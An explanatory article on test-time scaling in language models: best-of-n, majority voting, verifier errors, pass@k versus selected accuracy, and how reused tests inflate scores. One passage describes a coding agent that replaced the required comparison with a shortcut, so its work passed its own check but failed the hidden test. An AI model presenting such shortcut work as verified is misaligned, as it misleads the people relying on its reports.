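# What choosing the best of many answers hides about the language model that produced them

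## What each accuracy figure measures when a model answers many times

A language model produces text by sampling, one fragment of a word at a time, so the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Developers exploit this variation by drawing many answers to one question, using some procedure to pick one, and returning only that answer to the user. The picked answers are often well above single answers in accuracy, although the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) haven't changed. Researchers call the general approach of spending more computation when the model answers, instead of when it trains, test-time scaling. It is common in commercial systems. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, mention that OpenAI has reported results from voting over many answers, that Anthropic used selection by score in a "high compute" mode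 of Claude 4, and that Google DeepMind's AlphaCode filtered its programs with test cases.

A single set of sampled answers can yield several quite different accuracy figures. For example, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study from Meta, sampled eight answers from the model Qwen3.5-27B to each of 1,837 multiple-choice questions about videos and scored the same answers in four ways.

| What the figure counts | Accuracy |
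|---|---|
| One answer drawn at random | 55.6% |
| The most frequent of the eight answers | 58.9% |
| The answer picked by the best verifier, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.0% |
| Questions with at least one correct answer among the eight | 78.8% |

Twenty-three points separate the top row from the bottom one, and the model is the same in all four.

### The policy and the ways of picking from it

When a model answers a fixed question by sampling, each possible answer has some probability of coming out. This probability distribution, before any selection, is the policy. Its accuracy on the question is the total probability of all the correct answers. The sampling settings are part of the policy, just as the weights are. The most important setting is the temperature, and raising it shifts probability towards less likely answers. Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex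 in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They found that one of their smaller models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had a single try and at 0.8 when it had a hundred. Tuning the temperature for selection therefore changes the policy too, and probably makes its single answers worse.

The usual ways of getting from many answers to one are short enough to state in full:

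- Best-of-n: draw n answers, have a verifier score each, and return the one with the highest score.
- Reranking: draw n answers and put them in order of preference. Best-of-n is the case in which each answer gets its own score and only the top one matters. Other rerankers read the candidates side by side.
- Rejection sampling: draw answers one at a time and return the first that the verifier accepts.
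- Majority vote, also known as self-consistency: draw n answers and return the final answer that occurs most often.

Best-of-n draws a fixed number of answers, whereas the number drawn in rejection sampling depends on the question. With a verifier that never errs, a policy that is right 5% of the time needs 20 draws on average to get one that passes. Majority voting needs no verifier, but the answers must be short enough to compare, such as numbers or option letters (two correct programs may not share a line). It also needs at least three answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* that if ties go to the earlier answer, a vote between two answers always returns the first.

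### Verifiers and how they err

A verifier is anything that scores candidate answers or accepts and rejects them. It can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. If it gives scores, raising the acceptance threshold makes the first error less common and the second more common, and the ROC curve plots this trade-off.

Proof checkers come closest to never erring. Lean, for instance, reads a mathematical proof written in a formal language and checks that every step follows the rules. But the Lean (2026) release notes for 28 July describe a bug in the kernel, the core that does the checking, through which a malicious program could pass off a proof of any statement, even a false one. A checker with no bugs can still certify the wrong thing, because a formal proof guarantees correctness only relative to its formal statement, and someone has to translate the original question into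 that statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) takes this point about formal proofs from software verification. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical statements in Lean, lists translation errors such as missing brackets, a dropped hypothesis, or a formaliser forgetting that subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so that 3 − 5 equals 0.

Unit tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct output, so they miss any fault that those inputs do not trigger. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculated how often this happens on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems from the Codex paper. The calculation used data that Stroebl and colleagues released in 2024, which included programs from 17 models and their results on the original tests and an extended set of tests. The share of wrong programs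 that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

The remaining verifiers are trained models, and all of them make mistakes. An outcome reward model learns from answers labelled right or wrong and scores a complete answer; a process verifier also scores each step of a solution. A language-model judge is a general model prompted to judge whether an answer is correct. Judges are popular because they need no special training and work in any subject, but *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) reports that they often do worse on reasoning tasks than models trained for verification. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a judge picked at random from a panel of eight accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. Asking more judges helped little, because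 a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight.

How well a model verifies answers also depends on how it is asked to do so. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write olympiad-level proofs and rate its confidence in each. The ratings put a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure rose to 88% when a separate stage of the same system, running on the same model, reviewed the proofs.

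An oracle verifier makes no errors. Researchers usually approximate one by comparing each answer with a reference answer, which works only on questions that somebody has already solved. Even then, the comparison can mislead, because a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning and the reference answer can be wrong. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that one model failed to reach 100% on a set of grade-school problems because a reference answer was incorrect.

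### Pass@1, pass@k and selected accuracy

Pass@1 is the probability that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over questions. It measures the model alone. Pass@k, or coverage, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, also averaged over questions. Selected accuracy is the share of questions for which the selected answer is correct, so it measures the model and the selection procedure together.

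Pass@k takes some care to estimate. One could draw k answers, note whether any is correct, and move on to the next question, but a figure obtained this way is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of answers per question and counted the correct ones, c. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k answers from the n, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain no correct answer. Hence

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

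averaged over questions. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question, two of them correct, and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five answers from ten, and 56 ways to choose five from the eight wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 0.67. The shortcut is biased: averaged over many repetitions it comes out too low, because the formula is curved in such a way that underestimating the success rate costs more than overestimating it by the same amount gains.

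Coverage hides differences in how reliably a model answers different questions. The Codex paper shows three problems on which a single sample passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With a hundred independent samples, the probability of at least one success is practically 1 for the first two and about 0.39 for the third. Coverage at a hundred samples therefore barely distinguishes a problem that the model nearly always solves from one that it fails five times out of six.

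### The two factors of a selected score

If the returned answer is correct, there must have been a correct answer among the samples. It follows that

selected accuracy = coverage × (chance that selection returns a correct answer when the samples contain one).

Brown and colleagues call the two factors in this identity coverage and precision, while Yang and colleagues call the second one conversion. Because the second factor is at most 1, selected accuracy cannot exceed coverage. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) reaches the same bound for each question, since a selected answer scores 0 or 1 and can score 1 only if the pool already holds a correct answer. The bound holds even when samples depend on each other, so it also covers agents whose later attempts build on earlier ones. With an oracle verifier, selected accuracy equals coverage, as *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*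 (2025) notes, and best-of-n scores exactly pass@n. With an imperfect verifier, the second factor also limits selected accuracy. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives an idealised case in which selection succeeds 88% of the time when a correct candidate exists, so selected accuracy levels off at 88% as more draws push coverage towards 100%.

The second factor, how one answer is chosen, can change a score substantially by itself. Yang and colleagues drew three programs from the model GLM-5 for each of 100 competition programming tasks, and 88 tasks had at least one correct program. When GLM-5 itself read the three programs and chose one, it solved 55 tasks, fewer than the 66 it solved with a single attempt. In 27 of the 33 tasks lost this way, the model returned no valid choice. Using the first non-empty program in those cases raised the count to 78. Choosing the program that passed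 the most example tests printed with the task raised it to 87. Every method chose from the same programs, so the 32-point difference between 55 and 87 came entirely from the selection method.

The failures can be split further. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) reports results for 500 programs per task on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, using CodeT, a selection method that relies on model-written tests. CodeT returned a correct program on 26.3% of tasks. The best possible rule using the same test results would have reached 34.0%, so CodeT's rule lost 7.7 points. Another 8.9 points were out of reach of any rule using those results, because the tests did not separate the correct programs from the incorrect ones. On the remaining 57% of tasks, none of the 500 programs was correct. Dahal and colleagues make the same distinction for agents. They call a failed run coverage-bound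 if no correct solution appeared in it. If one appeared but the agent submitted something else, they call the run selection-bound, and a better verifier can fix only this kind of failure.

Published scores are harder to interpret when the verifier is also the grader. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% if they kept the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, and 77.5% if they kept one that passed the unit tests. The same unit tests decided what counted as solved, so the last figure is pass@100. A user without tests would get something nearer to 44.5%. Scores are also harder to interpret when a language model asked to choose among candidates can ignore them and give its own answer. In *Selecting or Solving?* this happened on up to about 13% of questions for one weak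 verifier, and the usual scoring credits such answers when they are right. Coverage is then no longer an upper bound on accuracy, because the final answer may not be among the candidates.

### Two policies with one score

In a hypothetical example, policy A is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 5% of the time on the other half, so its pass@1 is 47.5%. Policy B is right 9% of the time on every question. The samples are independent, and the verifier is an oracle.

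| Answers drawn | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 59.3% | 31.4% |
| 16 | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 99.8% |

At sixteen draws, policy A succeeds on nearly all of its easy questions and on 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, of its hard ones, which averages to 78%. Policy B succeeds on 1 − 0.91¹⁶ of all questions, also 78%. Someone who sees only the best-of-16 score cannot tell a model that is reliable on half of the questions from one that is nearly always wrong. On the same samples, pass@1 separates the two, and so would a measure that requires all sixteen answers to be right. Majority voting does too. If the wrong answers to each question agree with each other, policy A scores about 50% and policy B close to zero.

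Policy A's coverage is limited because its success rate varies between questions. If it had a 47.5% chance of solving each question, sixteen draws would cover more than 99.9% of them. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for a given average success rate, coverage is highest when all questions are equally hard. Real models' success rates also vary between questions, more like A's than B's. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Ten tries would give 96% coverage if the problems were equally hard, but the actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

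Something close to policy B also occurs in practice when answers are easy to guess. The video questions at the start of this section had six options each. A guesser who picks an option at random is right 16.7% of the time, and eight independent guesses include the correct option on 76.7% of the questions. Qwen3.5-27B's coverage with eight answers was 78.8%, only about two points higher, even though its pass@1 was 55.6%.

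When selection raises accuracy without changing the weights, there are three readings of what the gain shows about the model. One, which draws on Brown and colleagues, is that the model already had the ability but often fails to show it in a single sample. Another, which Iyengar credits to earlier work by Stroebl and colleagues on the limits of resampling, is that fallible verifiers accept some wrong answers, which limits the true gain and inflates the reported gain wherever the same verifier also does the grading. The third, from *Selecting or Solving?*, is that part of the gain comes from the verifier's own skill, since a verifier that can recognise the right answer might have produced it without seeing any candidates.

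## The view that selection brings out ability the model already has

A selection procedure only chooses among answers the model has already written, and the same weights produced both the answer it returns and the ones it discards. If a user asks for a program and receives the one in fifty that works, the model wrote that program. A wrong first answer is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot solve a problem. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct, is the better measure of what the model can do.

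Selection can also give only limited help. Picking one of n answers provides at most log₂ n bits of information, which is about 2.3 bits for five attempts and 8 for 250. Repairing a fault in a large program takes an edit that is right in many details, far more than 8 bits can specify, so the rest has to come from the model. The argument gets weaker as answers get shorter. An answer in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, is a whole number from 0 to 999, or just under 10 bits, so someone with the answer key could find nearly every correct answer among a few thousand random numbers in that range.

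The view also has a practical basis, because people who use a system care about what it returns. If a product makes five attempts and returns the best, its users never see a randomly chosen attempt. The selected score is therefore the right one for them, rather than the accuracy of one random attempt, as long as the product selects answers the same way the test did.

### Repeated sampling in 2024

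Much of the evidence for this view goes back to Brown and colleagues, who sampled the models of 2024 far more often than was usual. They used five sets of tasks:

- GSM8K: grade-school word problems.
- MATH: harder, competition-style problems.
- MiniF2F-MATH: MATH problems restated in formal language, so that Lean can check the proofs.
- CodeContests: competitive programming problems with hidden test cases.
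- SWE-bench Lite: real faults reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, which the model must repair so that the project's own tests pass.

They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem on the first four. On SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt is a long session of reading and editing code, they stopped at 250. Coverage rose steeply, and some of the largest increases came from weak models.

| Model and task | One sample | Many samples |
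|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M on MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |

At the time, the best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeated sampling could also be cheap. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

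However, the 56% is pass@250, because the project's own tests both chose the repair and graded it. Those tests were also unreliable on 11.3% of the problems, where Brown and colleagues got different verdicts when they ran them repeatedly on the same repair. Leaving those problems out gave similar results.

Coverage grew in a regular way. Brown and colleagues found that for most models and tasks it roughly followed the formula

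coverage ≈ exp(a·kᵇ),

where k is the number of samples and a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CodeContests, a is −3.88 and b is −0.11. The formula then gives about 2% for one sample and 5%, 10%, 16% and 24% for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds a few points, so the curve is close to a straight line when the number of samples is on a logarithmic scale. The fit was poor for the formal proofs. And on CodeContests all eight models in the Pythia family stayed at zero even with 10,000 samples, perhaps, as Brown and colleagues suggest, because their training data contained less code. That failure fits the view rather well, since sampling should not bring out an ability that the model lacks.

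Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct solutions to GSM8K problems to see whether the correct final numbers were lucky guesses, and found sound reasoning in 96. They read 15 solutions to problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time. Three of these belonged to a problem with a wrong reference answer, and 11 of the other 12 were sound. So even the rare correct answers mostly came from sound reasoning, at least for this model on grade-school problems.

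Pythia-160M's rise to 57% on MATH is more suspect. Guessing probably explains a good part of the increase, because the model is tiny, only the final answer counted, and many of the answers are small whole numbers. The Pythia models' score of zero on CodeContests supports this explanation, since a working program is nearly impossible to guess.

Brown and colleagues also reported the main difficulty for the view. On MATH problems they had no automatic checker that a user could have run, so they tried three ordinary ways of choosing among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by that score. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest improvement from any of the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting was bound to stop improving, since a correct answer that appears once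 in a thousand samples never becomes the most common one. The reward model could in principle have given such an answer the highest score, but mostly did not. If coverage measures ability, then on more than half of these problems the model had the ability but the user would not have benefited from it.

### Why coverage rises so slowly

The regular growth of coverage looks odd next to the arithmetic for a single question. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the samples are independent, then

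pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, each extra sample multiplies the chance of failure by 1 − p, so success approaches 1 exponentially. At p = 0.5, ten samples leave a failure rate of about 0.1%. The average over many questions improves more slowly. In Brown and colleagues' formula, the negative logarithm of coverage (the share of questions solved by at least one of k samples) is proportional to kᵇ, a power law. When coverage is high, this quantity nearly equals the share of questions still unsolved. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, b is −0.43, so ten times as many samples divide the unsolved share by only about 2.7.

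Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that both can be true because p varies between questions. After k samples, the model has almost certainly solved any given question whose p is well above 1/k, and almost certainly hasn't solved one whose p is well below it. The average failure rate therefore depends on how many questions have a p below roughly 1/k. If enough questions are extremely hard, that number shrinks slowly as k grows.

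The calculation is short. Write β for the size of the exponent, so that β is 0.43 in the MATH example, and suppose that near zero the density of questions with success rate p is C·p^(β−1), where C is a constant. For small p, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp). The average failure rate for large k is then approximately

∫ C·p^(β−1)·e^(−kp) dp = C·Γ(β)·k^(−β),

where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(β) is just another constant. Each question's failure rate falls exponentially, and their average falls as a power of k. In the simplest case the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so β is 1, and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). That is 9% after ten samples and 1% after a hundred.

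Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the average can follow a power law only if the distribution has this shape near zero. They checked their explanation on Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models and 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, and the distribution of single-sample success rates had the long tail of very hard problems that their explanation requires.

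The single-sample success rates therefore determine the whole coverage curve, even at ten thousand samples. Schaeffer and colleagues used this to forecast the curve. They fitted a distribution to the success rates and calculated the exponent from it. In tests on synthetic data, the relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the coverage curve directly.

The rise in coverage with more samples supports the view that the ability was there from the start, but that ability can be slight. Most of the questions that a model first solves between its thousandth and ten-thousandth samples are ones it gets right less than once in a thousand tries. Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every possible text some probability would reach full coverage with unlimited samples. Coverage is therefore informative about ability only at a number of samples that somebody would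 actually pay for.

### Selection without the answer key

The view is more persuasive when the selector has no access to the tests that decide the final score. Two systems from 2025 showed gains of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues that human reviewers had checked. In one of them, CodeMonkeys, by Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, the model wrote test scripts alongside its edits. The system used those tests to vote on the candidate edits, and the model then chose among the finalists. CodeMonkeys solved just over 57% of the issues.

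The other was OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Its developers trained a separate model, called a critic, to score complete attempts, using earlier attempts labelled by whether they had succeeded. The agent solved 60.6% of issues with one attempt at each, and 66.4% when the critic chose from five attempts.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, do without the special training and state the view outright: "Most models already possess the capability to solve many tasks". Their first piece of evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Together, the systems on the public leaderboard have solved all but one of the tasks (98.9%) at least once. That figure combines many different models, so it does not show that any single model could solve them all.

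Kwok and colleagues change how a language-model judge scores attempts at a task. The judge reads the records of two attempts at the same task and grades each on a 20-point scale. Ordinarily, the most probable grade becomes the score. Their method instead averages all 20 grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Suppose the judge puts 60% on a grade of 15 and 40% on 16 for one attempt, and 80% on 15 and 20% on 16 for another. The ordinary method scores both attempts 15, while the average gives 15.4 and 15.2. The judge repeats the grading eight times for each of three criteria: whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. The system then compares the attempts in pairs in a tournament and submits the winner.

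On pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts, ordinary judging produced ties 27% of the time, while the averaged scores never tied. With all three criteria combined, the judge preferred the successful attempt in 78.3% of pairs. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was older and cheaper than the models whose work it graded. An early version of the method, which Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) posted in April, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% to 86.4% by choosing among five attempts. In the July paper, choosing among five attempts raised GPT-5.5's score from 83.1% to 86.5%.

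A difference of 3.4 points on 89 tasks is about three tasks, so the GPT-5.5 result would be weak evidence by itself. Effects were larger in other experiments in the paper. With 20 attempts per task in a simpler agent framework, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 67.4%. On AIME problems, it rose from 71.5% to 90.0%.

In August, 机器之心's *「自验证」框架让开源模型反超 Fable 5，冲上 GitHub 热榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, described a further experiment by the Stanford team in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, judged its own attempts. Choosing among five attempts reportedly raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 79% to 88%. The benchmark's official leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% with Anthropic's own agent software and 80.4% with the benchmark's. If the result is right, a cheap model outscored one of the summer's strongest public models without a change to its weights or help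 from another model.

The July paper does not include this run, and the 9-point gain may depend partly on the starting figure. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a score of 82.7% on the same benchmark for a version of V4 Flash updated at the end of July. The gain from that score would be about 5 points. The model version or the agent software could explain the difference.

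The 88% also can't be compared directly with the July paper's figures. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and repairing them for version 2.1 raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. Some failures on the older version were therefore caused by defects in the tasks, and repairing those tasks revealed the agents' ability without any extra sampling. Version 2.1 had also become easy for the leading models. Terminal-Bench reports a score of 33.8% for Fable 5 on the next version, 3.0, so a lead gained on version 2.1 may not hold on harder tasks.

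### What the view requires of the verifier

Anyone who reads a selected score as the model's own ability must assume that the verifier is reliable on the task and adds little knowledge of its own.

A verifier's reliability is easy to overestimate. On the five GPT-5.5 attempts, the verifier returned a success for 94% of the tasks that had one (86.5 out of 92.1), but most of those tasks had several successes, and picking an attempt at random would have succeeded on 90%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between a single attempt and full coverage the verifier closed. The table gives this measure for two of Kwok and colleagues' experiments and for one from *The Self-Verification Cliff*, in which GPT-5.4-mini chose among eight of its own answers to AIME problems.

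| Candidates | Single attempt | Selected | Coverage | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-5.5 attempts, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| One attempt from each of three models, SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Eight GPT-5.4-mini answers, AIME | about 35% | 41.9% | 54.7% | 36% |

In each of these cases, the selected answers did not show most of the ability that coverage suggests. In the second, the selected score was only 1.4 points above that of the best of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, on its own. *The Self-Verification Cliff* found much the same for Gemini-3.5-flash, which closed 43% of the gap on AIME problems, and the gap was wider in absolute terms for the stronger of the two models. These results don't refute the view, because the models may well have ability that an unreliable verifier hides. They do show that the selected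 score and coverage are different estimates of that ability, sometimes more than ten points apart.

The second requirement is that the verifier should contain little information that the policy lacks. Brown and colleagues' results on GSM8K and MATH are the furthest from meeting it, because their oracle had the reference answers. The tests in SWE-bench also contain such information, because the people who wrote them knew what a correct repair had to do. The OpenHands critic was trained on the labels on earlier attempts, so some of its 5.8-point gain may come from that training.

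One of Kwok and colleagues' examples comes much closer. The task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In one attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In another, the agent gave up on the original query, ran it on a copy of the database with added indexes instead, and used that output for the comparison. This second solution passed the agent's own check but failed the hidden test.

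Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the flawed comparison. With the 20-point averaged score, it ranked the correct attempt higher in 77 of 100 gradings, while an ordinary five-point judge did so in 12 and recorded a tie in the other 88. To prefer the correct attempt, the verifier only had to detect that one agent had checked its work properly and the other hadn't, which didn't require being able to write the faster query.

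The clearest case is DeepSeek V4 Flash judging its own answers, because the policy and the verifier had the same weights and so no knowledge came from another model. But the gain then depends on the model both writing a correct solution in some of its attempts and recognising it afterwards, and coverage measures only the first ability.

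## The view that fallible verifiers cap and inflate the gain

Most verifiers accept some wrong answers. When a model seldom gets a question right, the verifier sees many more wrong answers than right ones, so more than half of the answers it accepts can be wrong. Drawing more samples doesn't help. People who take this view agree that selection raises accuracy, but they argue that false positives limit the gain and that the usual way of scoring overstates it.

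### The ceiling on accepted answers

The limit follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For a given question, let π be the probability that one sampled answer is correct, T the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A sampled answer is both correct and accepted with probability πT, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − π)F. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

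πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Take tests that pass every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, so that T is 1 and F is 0.05.

| Chance that one sample is correct (π) | Accuracy of accepted answers | Average draws until the tests accept one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 51% | 10 |
| 1% | 17% | 17 |

More sampling changes none of the accuracies. The draws are independent, so the first accepted answer is as likely to be correct if it comes on the second draw as on the two-hundredth. A bigger budget only makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something. (Verifiers that rank answers by score have no such fixed ceiling, and with them more sampling can even make the returned answer worse.)

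The same rule is easier to use in odds form. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by T/F, which is 20 for these tests, so even odds become 20 to 1 and odds of 1 to 99 become only 20 to 99. For accepted answers to be 95% correct when π is 1%, the tests could pass no more than about one wrong program in 1,900. As a rule of thumb, if π is small and the verifier accepts all correct answers, most accepted answers are right only when F is smaller than π. This is difficult to achieve on the very hard questions behind the growth of coverage at large sample counts. If a model solves a question once in a thousand tries and the verifier passes one wrong answer in a thousand, about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

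Rejecting correct answers also lowers the ceiling, unless F is zero. When F is zero, it only increases the number of draws needed. If the tests in the table rejected half of the correct programs, the 95% would fall to 91% and the 51% to 34%.

### Weak models and incomplete tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024; ICLR 2026) measured this ceiling for programming tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of tasks, both of which other researchers had extended with many more tests. The original tests were the verifier, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed the extended ones. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

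The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong, and the relation was close to linear across model families. Iyengar found, from the same data, that the original tests passed a far larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of Vicuna-7B's. The two findings are compatible because Iyengar measured F, whereas the share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on π. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass. The strong model's accepted programs are then 97% correct and the weak model's 85%, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though a larger share of them pass.

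Stroebl and colleagues conclude from this that if a strong model's single answers are right more often than a cheaper, weaker model's accepted answers, the weaker model can never match it by resampling against the same tests. For example, if 85% of the strong model's single answers and 80% of the weaker model's accepted answers are right, the weaker model's accuracy levels off at 80% as its sampling budget grows. In many cases, the models in the study were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

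The argument casts some doubt on Brown and colleagues' finding that five attempts by a cheap model beat one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same tests picked and graded the cheap model's repairs, so false positives may account for part of its lead.

Most of the false positives, wrong programs that passed the tests, came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the false positives and found mostly logical errors, mishandled unusual inputs, and code too slow for large inputs. One of these programs was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted them to whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because their lists contained only whole numbers.

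False positives, meaning wrong programs that passed the original tests, also followed style instructions less often than correct programs did. The prompts asked for a particular naming convention, short lines and functions, or a comment on every line, and the difference held for every model and every measure. A user who resamples until the tests pass may therefore get code that is harder to maintain as well as wrong.

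The strongest model in the study, GPT-4o, came out in 2024, and HumanEval has long been easy for leading models. Bayes' rule still applies to newer models, but the measured rates may not. Stroebl and colleagues note that they studied only programming, that different prompts could change the results, and that they did not check whether the models had seen the tasks in training. They did not try more varied sampling or let a model improve a program after it had passed. In their setting, the human-written tests never rejected a correct program. Users more often have to rely on generated tests, which can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones.

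### Why false positives become more common with more attempts

Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best limit on the number of attempts, up to 200, when false positives are penalized. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost a set number of points, and a task where no program passed scored zero. There was no penalty for computation. When a false positive lost four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was large enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

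Later attempts do harm because they go almost entirely to hard questions, where false positives are more likely. The model solves the easy questions within a few attempts, and sampling on them stops. On any one question, an accepted answer is equally likely to be wrong at every attempt, because each attempt is independent of the earlier ones.

A simplified model from the same paper makes this concrete by treating every task as either easy or hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks were easy, with a success rate of 87%, and 42% were hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests passed every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. Bayes' rule then gives these figures:

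| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still without an accepted program | Wrong programs among those accepted at this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | over 99% | 62% |

On the third attempt, the tests accept more wrong programs than correct ones. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, it is better to stop after two attempts.

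False positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but only gradually for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models. The best number of attempts was much higher for the latter two groups, especially when false positives did little harm, and Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason for the difference. They also do not say what level of harm is realistic, since a bug does far more harm in security software than in a throwaway script. The advice to stop after five attempts therefore applies less generally than the ceiling.

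Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar rise in mathematics. They had Qwen3-8B answer each problem up to eight times, and an automatic verifier accepted a response if its final answer matched the reference. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected response. Three mathematicians with PhDs then judged 100 accepted responses from each group without knowing which group each came from. They rejected 28% of the responses to problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. With samples this small, the difference between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large for that.

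These percentages aren't comparable with those for programs, because every accepted response matched the reference answer and the mathematicians were mostly rejecting right answers with unsound reasoning. Rao and colleagues also used two language models to judge accepted responses. The same rise appeared with both models, but each flagged at most about half as many false positives as the mathematicians did.

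Rao and colleagues also tested the effect of verifier errors more directly by replacing 20% of the reference answers with the number 0 and sampling Llama 3.1 8B. With two samples per problem, the model matched a corrupted reference in 4.3% of cases. With sixteen samples, it did so in 28.1%. The model and the verifier were unchanged, so the increase came from the extra chances to match a wrong reference.

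### Scores from tests that both select and grade

A benchmark can't reveal false positives if it uses the same tests to choose an answer and to grade it. Every answer that passes counts as correct, so if wrong answers occasionally pass, the score approaches 100% with enough samples. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but 5% of its attempts pass the tests anyway. After 50 attempts, there is a 92% chance that the problem counts as solved.

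Weak tests also inflate single-sample scores, though usually by less. In the simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, a single attempt passes the tests on 67% of tasks and is correct on 56%. With unlimited attempts, the pass rate rises to 100% and the share of correct answers to 72%. A benchmark that used those tests both to select and to grade answers would show a gain of 33 points, about twice the true gain of 16. Stroebl and colleagues could measure such differences only because somebody had written a second, larger set of tests.

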